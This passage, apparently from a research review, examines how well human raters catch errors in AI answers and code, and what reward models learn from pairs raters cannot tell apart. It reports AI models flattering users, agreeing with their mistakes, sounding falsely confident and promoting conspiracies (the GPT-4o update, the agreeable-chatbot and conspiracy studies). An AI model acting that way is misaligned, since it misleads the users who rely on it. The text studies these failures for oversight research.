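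Raters also seem to catch errors that they can spot without looking anything up. Hou and colleagues analysed a second, much smaller dataset, in which PhD-level raters had compared 169 pairs of answers with numbered citations. In some answers, a number in the text had no entry in the reference list, or an entry in the list was never cited in the text. A one-standard-deviation increase in these mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 percentage points. That is a large effect, but all the answers came from the same two models. If one model produced most of the mismatches and also wrote worse answers in other ways, the regression could attribute the effect of those other faults to the mismatches.

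Raters may miss an error because it is plausible or because refuting it takes an outside source. The evidence doesn't show which matters more, because the two usually go together. A wrong year for Marie Curie's prize, for example, looks plausible and takes a source to refute, while "ten cups of coffee a day" looks wrong without one. Researchers could separate the two factors by planting plausible errors that another sentence in the same answer contradicts.

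Checking that a cited link works takes less effort than reading the page, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) gives two examples from investment reports written by AI. One report stated that the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, and cited the government's page on the case. The page is real and on the right subject, but its timetable gives the closing date as 3 November. In the other example, the claim that Synopsys was acquiring Ansys for $35 billion was true, but the cited web address had never existed. A rater who only tested the links would accept the first citation and reject the second.

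## Can raters tell correct code from incorrect code?

A rater can often find a bug by reading a program closely or running it, without any outside source. But programmers still accept a lot of incorrect code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), Kaufman, Murali and colleagues found that 86 Python programmers recognised 73.9% of correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of incorrect ones as incorrect. They were about equally confident in both cases.

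### Assertions that look right

An assertion is a line of code that states a condition and raises an error if the condition is false. The ones in this experiment checked a function's result. For example, the function `common` takes two lists and returns the items that appear in both, sorted and without repeats. AI models had written these two assertions for it, in which `l1` and `l2` are the lists and `ret` is the result:

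```
Correct:
assert all(i in l1 and i in l2 for i in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))

Incorrect:
assert ret == sorted([value for value in l1
                      if value in l2 and ret.count(value) == 1])
```

The correct assertion checks that every returned item is in both lists and that the result is sorted and has no repeats. The incorrect one rebuilds the result from the first list without removing repeats. If the lists are [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function should return [1]. The incorrect assertion compares that with [1, 1] and raises an error, even though the function works. Of the people who saw the correct assertion, 92% judged it correctly, but only 10% of those who saw the incorrect one did.

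Across the whole experiment, programmers accepted 73.9% of correct assertions and 51.0% of incorrect ones (the false positive rate). If half of all assertions are correct, one that a programmer accepts has only a 59% chance of being correct (73.9 / (73.9 + 51.0)).

The 74% accuracy on correct assertions probably overstates how well people understood them, because anyone who accepts whatever looks plausible will score well on correct code. Kaufman and colleagues give separate figures for five functions, which show how often people accepted each version:

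| Function | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92% | 90% |
| `has_close_elements` | 77% | 82% |
| `match_parens` | 18% | 18% |
| `choose_num` | 61% | 40% |
| `any_int` | 82% | 25% |

For the first three functions, people responded almost the same way to both versions. With `match_parens`, most people rejected both. These pairs are close to indistinguishable, though the researchers chose the three functions for their large gaps in accuracy, which favours cases like this. The experiment also produced only about 14 judgments per assertion, and participants judged one assertion at a time. Seeing both versions side by side might have helped, because raters could then focus on where they differed.

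The incorrect assertion for `any_int` left out a requirement in the function's description, so people could find the error by comparing the two. People could notice the error in `common` only if they thought of a list with repeats. Ten more programmers explained their reasoning aloud and mostly looked for a failing example after they already suspected a problem. In the main experiment, people who caught an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average, while those who accepted one took 97.

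Most of the assertions came with a plain English explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they were exactly right. Some explanations were incomplete. For example, one said that the result of `common` is sorted but not that it has no repeats. With incomplete explanations, accuracy was 54.3%, compared with 62.7% without an explanation, while confidence rose from 3.99 to 4.25 out of 5. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only in comparison with exact explanations, and only narrowly (p = 0.037). The evidence for the rise in confidence is stronger.

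Neither programming experience nor skill in Python predicted accuracy. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, but people had to find the errors in only a line or two of code. Kaufman and colleagues expect longer programs to be harder to judge.

### Choosing between two programs

Raters have done better when comparing whole programs. Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, showed pairs of short Python programs to 18 software developers, with three developers judging each pair. In 660 pairs, one program was correct and the other had failed an extensive set of tests. Other pairs differed in speed or security. The researchers counted a tie as half a right answer, which gave the developers' majority verdicts 84.9% for correctness, 74.9% for speed and 59.7% for security. Separating the ties gives a clearer picture:

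| Difference between the programs | Right choice | Tie | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is incorrect | 76% | 19% | 6% |
| One is slower | 70% | 11% | 20% |
| One is less secure | 23% | 74% | 3% |

The developers averaged 6.8 minutes on each correctness pair and could test the programs by hand, which may explain much of their advantage over the people who judged assertions. They still missed details. One task asked for a count of certain lower-case letters, and all three developers overlooked the word "lower-case". In another pair, the programs differed only when the input was zero, and the developers could not tell them apart.

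In every security pair, an automated scanner had found a vulnerability in one program that it did not find in the other. The developers called 74% of these pairs equally secure, and none reported low confidence in their security judgments. When they picked a winner, they were correct about 87% of the time. Their ties therefore mostly reflect vulnerabilities they did not recognise. A reward model trained on those ties would learn to rate the safe program and the vulnerable one as equally good.

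Raters may notice an error in an answer and still prefer it. In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), developers compared ChatGPT's answers with human answers to programming questions. Their preferences correlated only weakly (0.26) with their own ratings of whether ChatGPT's answer was correct, and depended more on how readable and informative the answers were. Because the ratings recorded what the developers believed, unnoticed bugs can't explain the weak correlation. The developers may have been indifferent to correctness, but often both answers were correct, which left only style and detail to choose by.

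### Business users who never see the code

Many people who use AI to analyse data can't read the code it writes. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development, with no professional experience in programming or data science. Llama 3.1 analysed 27 weeks of sales and marketing data for a fictional television company. For each of eight tasks, participants read a plain-English account of the method and results and listed any shortcomings.

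To make participants careful, the researchers corrected the accounts by hand to match the code, warned participants on every task that the AI often made mistakes, and had them restate the method in their own words. The researchers also paid the three best performers a $6 bonus on top of the $8 fee.

Participants still didn't catch any one flaw consistently, and all ten missed some of the flaws that could lead to bad decisions. The study doesn't give an overall detection rate, but it gives figures for one error. The AI was asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, but it tested only $1,000. Five of the ten participants noticed this error.

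More participants missed other errors. When the AI tried to explain sudden peaks in sales, it ignored holidays, and most participants did not object, although seasonal sales are a basic part of marketing. When it looked for ways to maximise sales, it considered only spending levels and other factors that the company had already tried, and nobody pointed this out. Participants were better at finding explicit mistakes than omissions, perhaps because an omission gave them no specific statement to check.

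Virk and Liu then gave 18 new participants the accounts broken into clear steps. Half of the participants also saw two alternative methods beside each step. Eight of the nine people who saw only the steps noticed the single-price error, compared with four of the nine who also saw alternatives. Groups this small could differ by that much by chance. On four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws.

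These results don't directly give a false positive rate, because some of the flaws were possible improvements rather than errors, and a participant who noticed one may not have thought it worth listing. But conditions outside the study are usually less favourable, because nobody corrects the AI's account of its own code. A user who reads only that account can't tell whether the code does what the account describes.

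### OpenAI's critic study

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of code, and tested whether it could help raters find bugs. They needed programs with known bugs, so they paid contractors to insert subtle ones into ChatGPT's answers. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this requirement.

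One example was a function that should create n separate empty lists. The correct code, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, makes a new list each time. The altered code, `[[]] * n`, refers to the same list n times. If n is 3, both results print as three empty lists, but with the altered code, adding an item to one list adds it to all three.

Contractors also wrote their own critiques of programs. They came from the pool of people whose judgments OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per program. Even so, both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. The bugs chosen were ones that an AI critic sometimes missed, which made the task harder for the AI, so this choice can't explain the result. McAleese and colleagues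 attribute the contractors' results mainly to shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and to the difficulty of the bugs.

The researchers also used errors that ChatGPT had made itself and that a rater had already caught. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on these errors, and in over 80% on inserted bugs. They might have preferred a longer or more confident critique even if it was no more accurate, but they had a description of the known bug, so they could at least check whether a critique mentioned it.

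CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a first rater had marked "flawless", most of which was not code. Where it reported a problem, contractors looked at the answer again with the critique beside it. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly low ratings. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, so it is not an error rate for all "flawless" answers, and some of the gap between the two figures comes from that selection.

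The critics also invented bugs, much more often than people did. Contractors working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, and included fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. But some invented bugs remained, and OpenAI reported that its raters sometimes mislabelled answers after reading about bugs that did not exist.

In a further experiment, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between two solutions to a hard competitive programming problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They could not run the code, and critiques did not significantly help them. People chose correctly less often on harder problems, and the researchers could generate enough solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart. Choosing between solutions is closer to the task in RLHF than writing a review is, and the result suggests that a critic that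 finds more bugs will not necessarily improve raters' choices on the hardest pairs.

OpenAI later concluded that CriticGPT was not suitable for practical use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer reviewer that can read a project's whole code base and run programs. Both abilities helped it find more serious bugs with fewer false alarms. At OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments.

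That figure doesn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed. OpenAI accepted that it would miss some, because programmers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. The researchers also measured how many known bugs it could find, but people had already confirmed those bugs, so the test could not count any that both people and the reviewer had missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety. AI reviewers may also lack the same background information as their users. In a very small experiment in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), they caught every textbook bug, but anywhere from none to all of the bugs that required knowledge missing from the code.

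### What simple tests leave unseen

Raters can check a program by running it, which they can't do with a biography. *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a voting site where users see the results of both programs before they vote, and can interact with them or edit the code. In one example, two programs for a photo gallery look equally reasonable as code, but only one produces a good gallery when run. The researchers collected 4,731 votes on conversations in which code had run. They did not check the votes against known bugs, so we can't tell how many errors the voters missed.

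Running a program shows only what it does with the inputs that someone tries. Suppose a program has to decide whether a year is a leap year. The correct rule is that years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for century years that are not divisible by 400. A faulty program that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4 gives the right answer for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a rater who tries 2023, 2024 and 2028 will not see the bug. A rater who tries 1900 will see it, because the program wrongly identifies 1900 as a leap year.

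If a bug affects a share p of possible inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The faulty leap-year program is wrong for 3 years in every 400, so p is 0.0075. A rater who tests ten random years would miss the bug about 93% of the time, and would need to test around 400 for a 95% chance of finding it. A rater who knows the century rule needs only one test. Testing the cases where programs tend to fail therefore helps more than adding random tests.

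A rater who relies on a few simple tests can't tell which of the programs that pass them are correct and which are faulty. Suppose that 60 of 100 programs are correct, 30 fail on ordinary inputs and 10 fail only on rare ones. Simple tests rule out the 30, which cuts the share of wrong programs from 40% to 14% (10 of the remaining 70), but the rater can't see the bugs in those 10. When choosing between one of them and a correct program, the rater must go by something else, such as the layout or the comments. Training can then favour programs that merely pass such tests, as Wen and colleagues found in a programming experiment in 2024.

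Simple tests often miss security bugs because the bugs appear only when someone tries to misuse the program. McAleese and colleagues give the example of a function that should open only files inside a folder called `/safedir`. ChatGPT's version checks whether the file's path starts with `/safedir`. It passes the two obvious tests, opening a file in `/safedir` and refusing one in `/etc`. But it would also open a file in `/safedir_private`, a different folder whose path starts with the same characters.

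Tests can also be wrong. The function `has_close_elements` should return True if any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given limit. In the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, 82% of the people who saw the incorrect assertion for this function judged it correct. The assertion ignores pairs of equal numbers, so it raises an error when a working function returns True for [2, 2]. It also checks nothing when the function returns False. A rater who relied on it could reject a working program and accept one that always returns False.

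## How does tone affect what raters notice?

Tone is a surface feature, like length, because a rater can see which of two answers sounds more confident or more flattering without checking any facts. Raters might still miss a difference in tone, or it might change their judgment of something else, such as accuracy, without their realising it. For confident language, the evidence shows that people notice the tone when asked about it, and that it makes them report fewer errors. Flattery is harder to study because it usually comes mixed with agreement, and people often miss that a chatbot is agreeing with their mistakes.

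Suppose one biography of Marie Curie hedges the correct year of her chemistry prize ("probably in 1911") and another flatly states the wrong one ("in 1912"). A rater who doesn't know the year and overlooks the hedge has no reason to prefer either biography. But a rater who takes confidence as a sign of knowledge will pick the wrong one. If many raters do this, the reward model gets evidence for 1912, even though none of them believed anything false about Curie beforehand.

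### Confident answers and unreported errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) first examined which errors affect people's overall opinion of an output. They collected 900 outputs for three tasks: summarising news articles, writing product descriptions and answering how-to questions. One group of crowd workers scored each output from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Another group checked the same outputs for ten kinds of error: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, acting beyond what a chatbot can do, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, ignoring instructions about format or length, irrelevance, factual errors, misrepresenting the prompt, and self-contradiction.

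The researchers then used regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less, so a single preference score under-represents both. Four kinds of error made no difference, but they were also the rarest.

The small effect of factual errors doesn't show that people were indifferent to them, because the people giving overall scores may have missed them. The instructions told only the error-checkers to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia. The regression also used only the errors that crowd workers reported. If many outputs that passed as correct were wrong, the estimated effect would be too small.

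Hosking and colleagues also found signs that raters' opinions about one quality affect their judgments of another. As an attention check, they sometimes showed workers an answer to a different prompt. Workers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the prompt.

To test tone, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or authoritatively and persuasively, as if they knew the topic well. They also used hidden instructions to request simple or complex language. Crowd workers rated the assertiveness and complexity of the resulting 1,500 outputs, and their ratings matched the instructions, so people can tell a confident answer from a hesitant one.

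Other workers checked the outputs for errors. Because the tone might have changed how many errors the models really made, the researchers also checked a sample of 300 outputs themselves:

| Tone of the output | Crowd workers reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers reported the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers found the most. If the sample was representative, the workers caught at most 9% of the factual errors in assertive outputs (2.2 / 24.6), even assuming every error they reported was real. The same calculation gives at most 57% for cautious outputs. Misrepresentations of the prompt followed a similar pattern. Complex language had no such effect on reported factual errors (5.1% for simple outputs and 4.4% for complex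 ones).

The researchers' own figures are rough. A sample of 300 gives about 60 outputs for each instruction, so 12.5% and 24.6% represent only about 6 and 14 outputs with errors. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that their labels were not strictly unbiased. They noticed that cautious outputs tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, which would explain why they found fewer errors in them but not why the crowd workers reported more.

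The instructions asked the workers to judge each kind of error separately, so they weren't supposed to let confidence count. The tone may have influenced them without their knowing, or they may have consciously reasoned that such a hesitant writer had probably got something wrong. The experiment can't distinguish the two, and asking the workers afterwards might not have helped much, because people in Wu's choice-swap experiment readily justified answers they hadn't chosen.

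Assertive outputs also received higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68. This may be partly because better answers tend to sound more confident. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of rated quality. Hosking and colleagues treat this as only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the models also differed in other ways. These models are now old, and newer ones make different mistakes, so the size of the effect may have changed.

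### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users. It compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and how they used the product. The results suggested that these users liked the update. Automated tests of the model's behaviour also generally looked good.

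OpenAI's expert testers, who spend a lot of time talking to each new model, were less sure. Some said the model felt "slightly off", and some worried about the change in its tone and style, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. So the company had to weigh good test results against the testers' vague unease, and it went with the test results, a decision it later called wrong.

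OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over such problems even when user tests look good.

Flattery is partly a matter of frequency, which is one reason the problem was easier to see after release. A rater can see a compliment in a single reply, but can't tell whether the model would have given the same compliment to a worse idea. Suppose the old version praises the user in 20% of its replies and the new one in 50%. Someone who guesses which version wrote a single reply will be right 65% of the time at best. With 20 replies from the same version, they can guess "new" if seven or more contain compliments, and be right about 93%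 of the time. A rater who compares two replies and then moves on to another prompt can't count compliments this way.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the people in OpenAI's user test could have seen many replies too. OpenAI doesn't say whether they noticed the flattery. They may have noticed and enjoyed it, and a thumbs-up would look the same either way. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People who enjoy the praise at first may tire of it after a week.

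### Do people notice flattery and slant?

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) had 24 students each fix two faulty machine-learning programs, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on the same model, but one went along with the students' mistaken ideas and the other usually corrected them. With the correcting chatbot, students closed an average of 49% of the performance gap between the faulty program and a repaired one, compared with only 5% with the agreeable chatbot.

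Afterwards, the researchers asked the students whether they had noticed any differences between the chatbots:

| What the student noticed | Number of students |
|---|---|
| A difference related to agreement, such as one chatbot reinforcing their ideas | 7 |
| Some other difference, such as formatting or depth of explanation | 5 |
| No difference | 12 |

Students' ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly, though a study of 24 people could easily miss a moderate difference. They did rate the correcting chatbot higher for suggesting alternative ideas. Some had noticed a difference but blamed themselves for it. One thought the session with the agreeable chatbot had gone badly because their own questions were uninformed.

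The students used the chatbots one after the other, on different programs, so they never saw two answers to the same question. A rater comparing answers side by side would more easily see that only one agrees with the user, but a novice still wouldn't know which was right.

When discussing chatbots in everyday life, 12 of the 24 students described ones that answered inconsistently to keep agreeing with them. So people who miss agreement in a 10–15 minute session may recognise it over months of use. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports similar complaints from ChatGPT users, some of whom felt that its feedback had become meaningless because it would validate any position. These users had noticed the problem and chosen to discuss it, so their complaints don't show how many others had not noticed.

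People can also notice differences in how sycophantic chatbots are when researchers ask about them. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) used participants' perceptions to confirm that its sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots behaved as intended.

A larger set of experiments has also led to the claim that people can't detect sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 2,405 people read or receive advice about conflicts with others. Replies that endorsed the participant's behaviour got quality ratings 9–15% higher than replies that didn't. Stanford (2026) reported in a news article that people called the sycophantic and non-sycophantic AI objective at the same rate, and suggested that they couldn't tell when an AI was being too agreeable.

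That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because each participant used only one kind of AI and couldn't compare it with another. Cheng and colleagues report that participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", but someone can notice that an AI agrees with them and still think it objective because they believe they are right.

One of these experiments, with 804 people, varied whether replies were warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, separately from whether they agreed with the user. Agreement raised people's belief that they were in the right by about two points on a seven-point scale. Warmth had no significant effect on that belief, on their willingness to make amends or on their ratings of the reply's quality. This is compatible with the results on assertive tone, because warmth is different from confidence and nobody was looking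 for factual errors. It suggests that making a sycophantic model sound colder would do little to protect its users.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the model. People rated the version told to put accuracy before agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. But they did not rate the ordinary model significantly differently from a version told to agree even if accuracy suffered. In a separate automated test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong or alternative answer. The ordinary model finished with the right answer 59.6% of the time, compared with 8.7% for the version told to agree.

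But the participants were discussing opinions, so they had little chance to see a model abandon a correct fact. The ordinary model was also already quite sycophantic, which may have made the versions hard to tell apart. Because the instructions changed tone and agreement together, Naveed and Fain can't say whether people disliked being contradicted or just the way the accuracy-first version contradicted them.

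Raters can also fail to penalise slant. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. Participants rated the AI as more informative and more collaborative when it promoted the theory than when it debunked it. They could probably tell which side it was on, but their ratings give no sign that they noticed its arguments were misleading. Later corrections reversed the AI's effect on their beliefs, which suggests that they had missed the problems with its arguments rather than noticed them and not cared.

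## What does a reward model learn from pairs that raters cannot tell apart?

Under ideal conditions, a reward model learns to ignore any difference that raters miss, but real preference data rarely meet those conditions. Raters who overlook an error still choose based on other features, many pairs get only one label, and outputs with fewer errors often look better in ways that raters do notice. A reward model can therefore favour one output of an indistinguishable pair, whether or not it is the correct one.

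### The ideal case

Developers fit a reward model by lowering its loss, a number that rises as the scores fit the raters' choices less well. For a single choice, the Bradley–Terry loss is −ln of the probability that the formula gave to the output the rater picked. Suppose a share p of raters pick the correct biography of Marie Curie over the one with the wrong year, and m is the margin in favour of the correct one. The average loss is:

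loss(m) = −p × ln σ(m) − (1 − p) × ln σ(−m)

Here σ(m) is 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), the probability that the formula gives to the correct biography. The slope of the loss is σ(m) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(m) equals p, which means:

m = ln(p / (1 − p))

If the raters miss the error and guess, p is 0.5 and the best margin is ln 1, or zero. The average loss is then 0.69. A margin of 1 raises it to 0.81 and a margin of 3 raises it to 1.55, whichever biography scores higher. If the score includes a weight for each wrong date, and the two biographies differ in exactly one date, that weight must be zero for the margin to be zero.

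Guesses can still erase a correct preference that the reward model already had. A reward model usually starts out as a language model, whose training text may well have included the right year. If it initially scores the correct biography 1 point higher, training on evenly split labels will push that margin down to zero. The raters didn't know which year was right, but their labels have the same effect as if they had judged that the year doesn't matter.

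Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove a general version of this result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). If some set of scores can reproduce the raters' choice probabilities, the scores with the lowest loss reproduce them for almost every pair that raters compare. The guarantee applies to raters' choices, which may be wrong, and doesn't cover pairs that nobody compares.

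A margin of zero on an indistinguishable pair also requires a reward model flexible enough to fit all the raters' choices at once. In practice, a reward model scores every output with the same parameters, so fitting one comparison can disturb another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a linear reward model can rank two outputs the wrong way round even when every rater agrees on which is better. Fitting other comparisons can likewise move the margin on an indistinguishable pair away from zero, even when raters split evenly on it.

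### One label per pair

The derivation assumed that many raters judge the same pair. As Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang point out in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), developers often generate new outputs for each comparison, so an output may appear in only one comparison. A single label can't be an even split, and the best fit to that label alone is an infinitely large margin in favour of the chosen output. The scores stay moderate because the reward model has to fit thousands of such labels using features that many outputs share, such as length.

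Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 indistinguishable pairs with one label each. In every pair, one output has a wrong date that the raters miss, and one output is longer than the other. The raters choose the longer output 52.5% of the time. This would happen if one rater in twenty always took the longer output and the rest guessed. If length has nothing to do with which output is wrong, the best weight for the wrong date is still about zero, but the best margin for being longer is:

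ln(0.525 / 0.475) ≈ 0.10

The standard error of the weight on length, which measures how much the weight would typically vary by chance, is 2/√10,000, or 0.02. The weight is five times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Some other weights will be accidents. Suppose the reward model can also use 1,000 irrelevant features, such as whether an output has an even number of commas, and each of them favours one output or the other at random. Most of their weights will be close to zero, but the largest will be about 0.06. Collecting more labels shrinks the accidental weights and leaves the weight on length where it was:

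| Indistinguishable pairs | Weight on length | Standard error | Largest chance weight among 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.006 |

A margin of 0.10 is small enough that any real difference in quality that raters notice should outweigh it. But when two outputs differ in nothing else that has a weight, the margin alone determines which one scores higher. The reward model therefore always gives the longer of two such outputs the higher score, although raters chose it 52.5% of the time.

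Majority voting makes this worse. Developers who collect several labels per pair often keep only the majority's choice. If five raters judge each pair, and each independently has a 52.5% chance of choosing the longer output, the majority will choose it about 54.7% of the time. The best margin for length rises from 0.10 to 0.19, even though each rater's preference for length is unchanged.

### Scores for tied outputs

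Trained reward models do give different scores to outputs that raters call equal. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. In MultiPref, four people compared the two outputs and could declare a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five people scored each output from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated equal scores as a tie. They then looked at how strongly reward models favoured whichever output they scored higher:

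| Reward model and dataset | Pairs with an agreed winner | Pairs that most raters called a tie |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Trained on majority labels, MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Trained on every label, MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Trained on majority labels, HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Trained on every label, HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The figures are average Bradley–Terry probabilities. A reward model that treated tied outputs as equal would score 0.50 in the last column. Skywork, a large reward model and one of the best at the time, averaged 0.76, a margin of more than 1. The models trained on every label came closer to 0.50 than those trained on majority labels, as expected from the arithmetic of majority voting. However, they were also less decisive about pairs with a clear winner.

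These averages can't fall below 0.50 because they always describe the output with the higher score, so random errors in the scores would also push them up. Margins of 0.32 that favoured either output at random would be enough to produce the lowest average, 0.58. Some of the tied outputs were probably equal in quality, others may have differed in ways that raters missed, and a minority of raters may have had a preference.

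Better evidence of a consistent preference comes from changing one surface feature at a time. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied a Mandarin phrase that means "not X, but Y", which chatbots use far more often than people do. In answers that contained it, they reordered the phrase to "Y, not X", which keeps the meaning the same. They then kept only the pairs in which an AI model had given both versions the same score for general quality. When ties in their own scores were left out, three of five reward models preferred the original wording in 73–78% of pairs. The fourth had a weaker preference for the original, and the fifth preferred the reordered version.

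Part of this preference may be deserved, because the rest of each answer was written around the original phrase and the reordered sentence may fit less smoothly. Still, the reward models disagree, which suggests that the weight each one gives such wording depends on how developers trained it. Reward models also do not always prefer more words. In an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model scored answers to a question about the capital of Italy. It scored "Rome" higher than "It is Rome" or "Rome, also known as The Eternal City", though all three are correct.

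*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests how reward models score equally good answers. Its Ties section has 102 prompts that each have several such answers. One prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, so "red" and "green" are both right. A reward model does well if it scores every right answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. If a model gives "red" 5 points, "green" 2 and the wrong answer "pink" 1, the order is correct, but the 3-point gap between "red" and "green" is larger than the 1-point gap between "green" and "pink". The 21 systems that the paper lists as the best on the whole benchmark, including some AI judges, scored between 67 and 91 out of 100 on Ties.

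In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had an AI model propose surface patterns, then tested which ones went with the benchmark's labels. In Ties, answers much longer than the prompt had twice the odds of being wrong, and 84% of them were wrong. They present this as another sign of the known link between reward and length. But that link is that reward models favour longer answers, and they analysed the benchmark's labels, not the scores of any reward model. The finding is better read as a flaw in the test, because a reward model that favours short answers can gain points on Ties without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

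Longer answers do still tend to score higher elsewhere. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of about 0.27 to 0.37 between length and score in several reward models, including some trained to have no length bias. Some of that correlation may be legitimate, because longer answers can be better.

### Visible signs of correctness

A reward model that gives no weight to correctness can still score correct outputs higher on average. Suppose writers who check the dates in their biographies also tend to add headings, so 70% of correct biographies have headings and only 40% of incorrect ones do. Raters can't judge the dates, but they like headings, so the reward model learns a positive weight for headings and none for correct dates.

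If a developer pairs correct biographies with incorrect ones at random, only the correct biography has headings in 42% of pairs (0.7 × 0.6), and only the incorrect one does in 12% (0.3 × 0.4). In the remaining 46%, the two score equally. If ties are settled by a coin toss, the reward model picks the correct biography in 65% of all pairs. A developer who measured this could easily conclude, wrongly, that the model had learned to recognise wrong dates.

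The result depends entirely on how often headings and correct dates go together:

| Correct biographies with headings | Incorrect biographies with headings | Correct biography picked |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40% | 65% |
| 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 90% | 40% |

AI judges have shown this pattern. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers to questions about images. In the original data, the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the more informative answer was wrong half the time, accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that ignored the image and always chose the more informative answer would have scored 68% on the original data and 50% on the rebalanced data. These judges were not reward models trained on raters' choices,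 but a reward model that relied on how informative an answer was would fail in the same way.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that reward models rely on several correlated features that each carry some information about quality, and that attempts to remove the effect of length have lowered the models' overall accuracy. Developers therefore shouldn't necessarily remove the weight on every surface feature.

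As an exception to the ideal case, correctness can also gain some weight of its own. Suppose raters respond to a general impression of care that the reward model can't measure well. If biographies with correct dates tend to give that impression, the reward model can predict the raters' choices better by using correct dates as a stand-in for it. The model would then learn to prefer correct dates even though the raters never checked them. Labels on pairs that differ only in a date would reduce this weight, because raters' choices on those pairs split evenly.

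### Reward models trained on flipped labels

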